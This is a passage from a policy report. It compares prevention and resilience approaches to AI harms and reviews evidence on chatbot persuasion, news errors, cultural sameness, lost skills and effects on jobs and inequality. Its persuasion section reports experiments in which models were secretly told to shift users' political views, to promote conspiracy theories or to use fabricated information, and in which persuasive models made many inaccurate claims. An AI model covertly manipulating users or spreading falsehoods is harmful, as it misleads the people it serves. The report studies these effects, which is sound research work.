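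Their view has developed as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will sweep institutions aside, among whom they count many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They argue that institutions slow AI's effects and provide stability, but need serious reform to keep doing so.

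### Resilience in practice

A resilient society limits the damage when something goes wrong and keeps its main functions, even if nobody predicted the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on openly available models.

Resilience against cyberattacks means paying people to report software flaws, fixing those flaws faster, and giving hospitals and power grid operators tools that only technology companies now have. Resilience against biological weapons means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

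A prevention regime for misinformation would test models for persuasiveness and restrict those that scored too high. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls inside the model often fail because the model lacks context. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is marketing a product or trying to steal a password, and it would have the same problem with a persuasive article about vaccines. They would instead strengthen the institutions around the model. They suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, and having a regulator oversee compulsory negotiations between those companies and publishers, who currently can't bargain collectively.

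To limit inequality, a prevention regime might hold back systems that replace too many workers. A resilience approach would allow these systems and spread the gains through training, stronger safety nets and redistribution. It would also promote competition, including through open models. This conflicts directly with prevention, because licensing that keeps dangerous models away from terrorists also protects the few licensed companies from competitors. A government could therefore reduce an acute risk through licensing but increase the concentration of power.

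Resilience has a practical advantage against diffuse harms because it doesn't require proof of what caused them. A government can support local newspapers without knowing how much of their decline AI caused, whereas a regulator who wants to restrict a model for lowering trust in the news has to show that the model is responsible, which is very hard.

Gebru and colleagues would object to much of this. They rejected the 2023 letter's suggestion that society must "adapt" to AI, because adapting lets a few companies decide what to build and leaves everyone else to cope. If the public pays for adapting, the harm remains an externality. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed tax partly addresses this objection, but it is in some tension with the reply to Thompson, which recommends resilience partly because it "does not impose costs on AI companies".

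Resilience also takes a lot of routine work. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended against cyberattacks, and that company efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing are important but insufficient. They accept that governments have underinvested in resilience, and blame slow procedures and the number of agencies that have to cooperate. They note that it is much easier to issue an order to a few companies.

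Resilience also fits a shock better than a slow decline. A country recovers from a cyberattack by restoring the systems that failed, but there is no equivalent moment of recovery from twenty years of falling trust. Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen the free press as a defence, but they also fear that AI will damage it. Resilience to such harms has to include preventing the decline, even if nobody restricts a model.

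### The same boundary for opposite reasons

Supporters of the narrow definition exclude diffuse harms because they want catastrophes to get special treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that most of that treatment is wise. They oppose restricting who may have powerful AI and want regulators to focus on how people use it. But the two camps can still agree on particular laws. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as useful however AI turns out, and SB 53 contains all three.

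There is more disagreement about how to rank the harms. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to base them on. That makes their own ranking harder to defend. History can show that a new technology is more likely to cause inequality than human extinction, but calling inequality "far more important" also requires judging how bad each would be and how unlikely extinction is. They say their ranking depends on AI being a normal technology, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that.

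Those who want diffuse harms inside the definition worry that harms left out of it will get weaker protection. Under the European Union's code of practice, for instance, developers are asked to do less about risks that the code doesn't list. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow idea of safety makes "safety-washing" easier, because a company can advertise its work on future catastrophes while fighting rules on the harm its products do now. Researchers who study present systems would also have to justify their work by how it helps against some future disaster, even when the present harm is reason enough to do it.

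The fourth camp can answer that labour law, media policy and competition law are better tools for these harms than a safety framework. This answer has some support for misinformation, which state committees discuss about as often as researchers do. It is weaker for the devaluation of human cultural work, because rules on catastrophe leave that harm out and *Regulating AI* found that the committees seldom discuss it at length.

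## What the evidence shows about information and culture

All four camps make assumptions about how much AI is already changing what people believe, read and write. Researchers have measured some of these changes, mostly in individuals and over minutes or weeks. An assessor needs to know whether each change is real, how large it is, and whether it fades when exposure stops.

### Persuasion in paid experiments

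*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale. Conversations averaged nine minutes. People who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the position it argued for than people who had no such conversation. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 10.5 points. A month after participants talked to an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

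Model size and personal data mattered less than many people had feared. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and personal data about the participant added less than half a point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best.

That instruction also made the models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims from the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system built to be as persuasive as possible would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it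 became less accurate and no more persuasive.

In *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported similar experiments run around real elections. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate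 claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether conversing with an AI model persuades people more than reading a message from it. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

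People in these experiments talked to a chatbot because they were taking part in a study. Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, and Lin and colleagues didn't observe how anyone voted. Experts disagreed about what this implied. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, thought the results probably understated the danger, because exposure in real life is continuous and cumulative.

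### Persuasion in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested continuous exposure in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants kept an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

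| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a five-point scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, people it reached | 0.068 | 0.09 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The open conversation moved 21 people in 100 on a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month. The stealth treatment moved about 1 in 100, an estimate that can't be distinguished from zero.

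The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise it, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

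Part of the gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. But timing probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

These results count against the idea that small nudges must add up, the worry behind Li and colleagues' call to study long histories of use. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, yet their views shifted no more. Compared with the control group, participants who received persuasive conversations also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

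Eight weeks is still a short time, and Velez and colleagues did not train a model specifically to persuade, as a company could. Small effects can also decide close elections. Suppose 30% of voters use one company's chatbot, and it secretly moves 1 in 100 of them from one candidate to the other. The margin would change by 0.6 percentage points. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida, where his margin was about 0.009 points.

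### Correcting beliefs and spreading falsehoods

AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then looked for the cause by removing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect survived when they told participants that the AI wanted to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI not to use facts or arguments. A person with the same evidence might therefore do about as well,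 but few people know enough to answer whatever theory a stranger brings up.

The method is weaker when there are few facts to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. In the Trump study, people who had talked to the debunking AI were still less inclined two months later to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk study, the AI had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, though general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower.

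A chatbot can use the same skill to mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI that promotes a conspiracy theory is not inherently less persuasive than one that debunks it. Later corrections reversed the damage, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced it. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. So whether chatbots leave the public better or worse informed depends heavily on how a few companies configure them, which is a reason to worry about concentrated control even if the present effect is good.

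### Errors in news answers

People who ask a chatbot about the news may get a wrong answer, even though most of them aren't using a system designed to persuade them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

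The assistants gave these answers in May and June 2025, so the figures don't describe current models. An earlier BBC test found significant problems in 51% of answers, but it used different questions and only English, so it's hard to infer a trend.

The test also had no human comparison. In 2005, the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked sources quoted or consulted for stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and they reported errors in 61%. His standard of error was different, and many of the mistakes were small, so this doesn't show that chatbots were more reliable than newspapers. But to estimate the harm AI does, an assessor needs to know what people would otherwise have read and how accurate it was. A chatbot may leave people worse informed than a good newspaper would, but better informed than rumours on social media would.

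### Who pays for the reporting

A chatbot that summarises the news accurately can still harm the information environment if it draws readers away from the people who reported it. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits with a summary. The summaries might not have caused the whole difference, because Google doesn't show them at random and they may appear more often for questions that need only a short answer.

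Google search traffic to news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published in January 2026. AI summaries are a plausible cause, but Google also changes its ranking rules, and readers were already moving to video and social media.

The causal evidence is better for Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) compares it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu's model of knowledge collapse describes this kind of loss, in which people get private answers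 and stop adding to what everyone can read. The decline doesn't show that programmers as a group now know less, because they may learn the same things from the chatbot.

Vincent and colleagues argue that producers of information will cut back if they can't earn a return on it. Earlier competition from the internet had this effect on newspapers. Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin studied the spread of Craigslist, a website for free classified ads, across American cities. Newspapers that had relied on classified ads cut staff and covered politics less, and voters in the affected areas became more partisan. To establish the same effect for AI, researchers would have to trace how lost visits reduce revenue and lead to fewer reporters, and then identify what people in those communities no longer learn as a result.

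### Elections after the fact

Before the 2024 elections, many officials and journalists warned of a flood of deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan later examined 78 election deepfakes from *WIRED* magazine's database. Half had no deceptive purpose; some campaigns, for instance, had openly used AI to translate speeches. They concluded that in most of the deceptive cases, people could have made equally misleading material cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers found during that year's major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 27 pieces of AI content that went viral across the British, French and European Parliament elections.

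Counts like these miss fakes that nobody identified, and they don't measure whether fakes changed votes. Still, given these counts, deepfakes are unlikely to have been a large part of what voters saw. By late 2026 fakes were much easier to make, so the low counts from 2024 may not apply to later elections.

Velez and colleagues report that in the last week of September, before the US midterms of November 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. These small shares limit how much persuasion could have taken place, but they don't show whether it changed any election result.

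A more diffuse danger is that people will stop believing genuine evidence. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* with five experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake video was cheap to make. The spread of such video since then could have made the excuse more believable.

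### What happens when people stop

If a technology harms people only while they use it, they should recover after they stop. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterms. Those who did became somewhat less polarised on political issues and slightly happier, but they also knew less about the news.

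Before the 2020 election, Allcott and another group of colleagues ran a much larger experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, paying some of them to stay off the platforms for six weeks. The effects on polarisation were smaller this time, close to zero. As before, people who left Facebook knew less about current events, though they may also have been less likely to believe false stories.

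Studies elsewhere suggest that less exposure is not always better. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found that people who left Facebook around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide came to think less of other ethnic groups, particularly if they knew few members of those groups offline. Tiago Ventura and colleagues asked Brazilians to avoid photos and videos on WhatsApp before the 2022 election. Participants saw much less misinformation but were no better at telling true stories from false ones.

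These experiments are evidence against the view that social media causes most of what is wrong with politics, but they can't settle the matter. A person who leaves a platform for six weeks still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who stayed. If the platform changes what newspapers cover or what candidates say, it affects both those who left and those who stayed, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the effect. The same problem would arise if researchers paid people to stop using chatbots.

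### Sameness in what models write

One way to test for cultural degradation is to measure how similar texts are. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its subject and phrasing. Researchers then score how closely two lists match, with 1 as the maximum.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also close, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe an iPhone case, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI used some identical phrases.

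Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will score as similar on this measure. One answer may compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short English metaphors about time. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the original comparison with unrelated texts suggested. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

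The best-known example in the dispute concerns metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues also found many rarer ideas, but a river appeared in 90% of the answers that Jiang's team had shared with them. Their finding corrects the two-cluster description but doesn't make the models look much more imaginative. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

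People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers to compare with the models', but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of them. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave models and people standard tests of creativity and found that the models' answers were more alike than the people's.

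Some of this is easy to change. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models that they were poets known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Companies could make such changes without users having to do anything, but most users will see whatever the default setting produces.

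### Sameness in what people write

Similar output from models affects culture only if people adopt it. The early evidence came from small experiments on creative writing. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that people who were given ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers thought were better, but the stories were more alike. Models have changed a lot since then, and researchers have since studied whose style people move towards.

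Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some had an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. The essays of Indian participants who used it moved closer to American ones in style and content. The AI tended to suggest pizza and Christmas, and descriptions of Indian customs lost detail. This loss of variety was measurable and fell mainly on the Indian participants. The tool saved both groups time, but the Americans gained more from each suggestion. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show whether Indian writers would keep the new style, resist it, or ask for a better tool.

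Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched millions of biomedical abstracts for words that language models overuse, such as "delves", and estimated that authors had used AI for at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found such words becoming more common in recorded talks and podcasts, so people seem to be picking them up in speech. These findings are good evidence of change across a whole population, but not of degradation, since new words spread through languages all the time.

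AI can also add variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed participants in more than 40 countries ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with AI ideas. When the share of AI ideas was high, participants' ideas became more varied as a group, but individual ideas were no more creative. This result may differ from Doshi and Hauser's partly because these participants saw a few AI ideas among many examples, whereas Doshi and Hauser's received AI help with their own stories.

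Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that scientists who began using AI published considerably more. The gains were largest for those likely to find writing in English difficult, and users cited a wider range of earlier work. But polished prose stopped being a sign of good research. Among papers written with AI, more complex writing was associated with lower quality. Kamyshev predicted this kind of damage to signals, which occurred as more people became able to take part in research.

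### Loss of skill

Loss of skill is easier to define, because researchers can take the tool away and test people without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly, but on a later exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely avoided the later loss.

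Adults learning something new can have the same problem. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, published in January 2026, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish the work significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write everything.

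These people failed to acquire a skill, which is different from losing one. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients could explain part of the drop.

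If AI helps doctors find more growths while it is running, patients may still be better off overall. But a hospital whose doctors have lost some of their skill will cope less well when the software stops working, for example in a cyberattack, so this diffuse loss of skill could increase the damage from an acute event. An assessor could estimate the added damage from how often such systems fail, how long they stay down and how much worse the staff perform without them.

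The loss also depends on how people use the tool. In a trial at Harvard by Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class taught by experienced instructors. It is less clear whether ordinary chatbot users can recover a lost skill by practising again, because the Turkish and Polish studies measured performance without AI but did not track relearning.

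### From individuals to societies

Experiments have shown that a short conversation with an AI can change a person's political views, that much of the change can last a month, and that some ways of using AI leave people less able to work without it. They haven't shown that AI has made any society worse informed, changed the result of a national election or impoverished a culture.

Adding up the individual results would not settle these questions. If chatbots for two rival parties each move some voters, the effects may largely cancel out. People may also turn away from a source that seems biased, and Velez's participants were already less willing to keep using theirs. But effects can be larger for a society than for any one member. If a town loses its only reporter, for example, even people who never use AI can stop hearing about the council.

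Surveys don't yet show a collapse in trust in news. In the Reuters Institute's annual surveys of several dozen countries, about 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time each year from 2023 to 2025, while chatbots spread to hundreds of millions of users. These figures don't show whether AI affected trust, which might have risen without it.

Comparing places that adopted a technology at different times can reveal more. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges after 2004 to show that it worsened students' mental health. Because whole colleges gained access together, their result included effects that passed between students, which the deactivation experiments mostly miss. AI has spread too fast to allow many such comparisons, but Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and schools, newspapers and hospitals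 still adopt AI at different times. Researchers who record skills, local reporting and public knowledge before a system arrives could later tell whether the system changed them.

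## What the evidence shows about who gains and who loses

AI could widen the gaps among workers, between workers and owners of capital, and between rich and poor countries. One gap can narrow while another widens. For example, a chatbot that lets trainees work as well as veterans narrows the gap between them, but it may also lead their employer to hire fewer trainees and keep the savings.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

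The most detailed American figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls covering more than 26 million employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

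Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of mass job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their headline figure is that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89 is 19% less than 110), up from 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and the rest from an actual decline. Older workers show no comparable gap.

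Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, than at what people learn on the job.

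Critics have offered other explanations for the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for both, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

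Some of the weaknesses they acknowledge are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that most of that discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration. The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. But SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

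### France and Canada

In October 2026, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported a similar pattern in French administrative records. The researchers counted people starting and leaving permanent jobs, and used a language model to rate how much of each occupation AI could do. Translators and journalists were among the most exposed. The figures for people aged 21 to 29, from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, appear below beside the American ones.

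| Outcome since November 2022 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| US employment, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| French permanent hires, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| French permanent contracts ending, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | −23% | −6% |

The fall in hiring amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent jobs a year for young people in the exposed occupations. Yet Banque de France's *Generative AI* page reports no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Both can be true if employers also lose fewer staff. Suppose a group of employers has 1,000 young staff, and in a normal year hires 200 and loses 200. If hires and departures fell as much as they did in France, it would hire 144 and lose 154. Its staff would shrink by only ten, but someone looking for a first job would find over a quarter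 fewer openings.

By contrast, Statistics Canada economists Mehdi and Frenette found in January 2026 that employment had generally grown regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They named the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States as other possible causes of recent trends. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses had hired less since chatbots appeared, but regardless of exposure to AI. A newer Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, had similar findings.

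The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The American study compares employment, while the French one counts hires, which react much faster. The January report covered people aged 15 to 29, including teenagers in shop and restaurant jobs, which AI hardly affects. Brookings describes several prominent studies that combine an exposure score with employment records. These studies compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so anything that hurts the less exposed occupations makes AI look harmless.

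Canada's trade dispute may have done that, because tariffs hit factories and warehouses, where few jobs are exposed to chatbots. Statistics Canada's *Economic and Social Reports, April 2026* (2026) put business investment in buildings and machinery at the end of 2025 at 1.6% below its level before the dispute. TD Economics attributes Canada's weaker demand for labour mainly to the business cycle. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while people in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs. The Bank measured the change from 2019, so AI can't explain all of it.

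None of the three countries' results shows mass layoffs and all show weak hiring of young people, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. They differ on whether hiring is weaker where AI is more useful. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) says that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time has passed and few firms use it heavily.

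Missing out on a first job costs someone more if entry-level jobs don't come back. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less than others, and that most of the loss faded within ten years. But recessions end, whereas employers could stop training beginners permanently. In that case, graduates may not catch up, and firms will eventually run short of experienced staff.

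The losses may also fall unevenly between men and women. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports that women hold nearly 63% of the 4.5 million French jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 49.5% of all jobs. Exposed jobs include some that AI makes easier, so exposure doesn't always mean loss. For instance, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents and found that an AI assistant raised their productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains for the least experienced. Yet the ADP data show young people's employment falling in customer service. AI may reduce inequality among people who have such jobs while increasing it between them and people who can't get one.

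### Workers and owners

Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but did not expect to cut their prices much. If they are right, customers will receive little of the gain, and most will go to the remaining staff, the firms' owners and the companies that sell the AI. A euro-area survey from the Banque de France (2026) is more encouraging about jobs, since heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services expected to hire faster. That could mean that AI creates jobs, or only that growing firms buy more AI.

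The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to owners as profits, interest and rent. A fall in the labour share makes incomes more unequal if a few people own most of the capital. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, total income is 100, and the richest tenth of people receive 30% of wages and 80% of capital income.

| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 50% |
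|---|---:|---:|
| Richest tenth, from wages | 18 | 15 |
| Richest tenth, from capital | 32 | 40 |
| Richest tenth, total | 50 | 55 |
| Everyone else, total | 50 | 45 |

Each percentage point of total income that moves from labour to capital raises the richest tenth's share by half a point, because they receive 80% of capital income but only 30% of wages. If they received 30% of capital income too, the shift would not change their share. In this example, if AI raised total income by more than about 11%, everyone else would be better off than before in absolute terms, though further behind the richest tenth.

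Real ownership of shares is at least as unequal as in the example. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares and mutual funds held by households, and the poorer half own about 1%. The labour share has also been falling. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for American businesses outside farming, it was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century and dropped to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall happened before ChatGPT was released, and economists still disagree about its causes, so it is a poor measure of AI's effects.

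Investors clearly expect AI's owners to do well. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after one day. The share price fell below the offer price within a week, then rose to about 45% above it by early December. Valuations this volatile depend on expected future profits, and shareholders would lose money if those profits fell short.

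Control of these companies is more concentrated than ownership. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a charitable foundation held about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%, and many of Microsoft's shares belong to pension and index funds. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta but a much smaller share of its stock, and Google's two founders together hold a majority of the votes at its parent, Alphabet. A government could therefore spread the income from AI quite widely, through pensions or taxes, while leaving the decisions with the same few people.

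### Rich countries and poor ones

Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the same year that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters on its list, and China about 15%. The list included only the clusters Epoch AI could identify, which were a fraction of the world's total. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, estimated that the United States accounted for about 70% of private investment in AI in 2023.

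Countries can use AI without building it, but use is also unequal. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 14% in the "Global South", and that the gap had grown slightly in six months. A study by OpenAI and Harvard economists found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. These findings are compatible because a country that goes from 2% to 6% triples its use but gains fewer percentage points than one that goes from 25% to 30%.

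The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Poor countries have fewer office jobs, so AI would threaten fewer workers there but also make fewer of them more productive. In a 2025 paper, IMF economists calculated that AI could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Poor countries would still grow in that estimate, but they would fare worse if AI closed off a route out of poverty. Call centres and back offices, for example, employ well over a million people in the Philippines, and chatbots can take over much of their work.

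The divide also exists among rich countries. The Banque de France survey found a correlation of 55% between how much firms in each euro-area country had already invested in AI and how much they planned to invest, so the leading countries seem likely to move further ahead.

### Dearer phones and free chatbots

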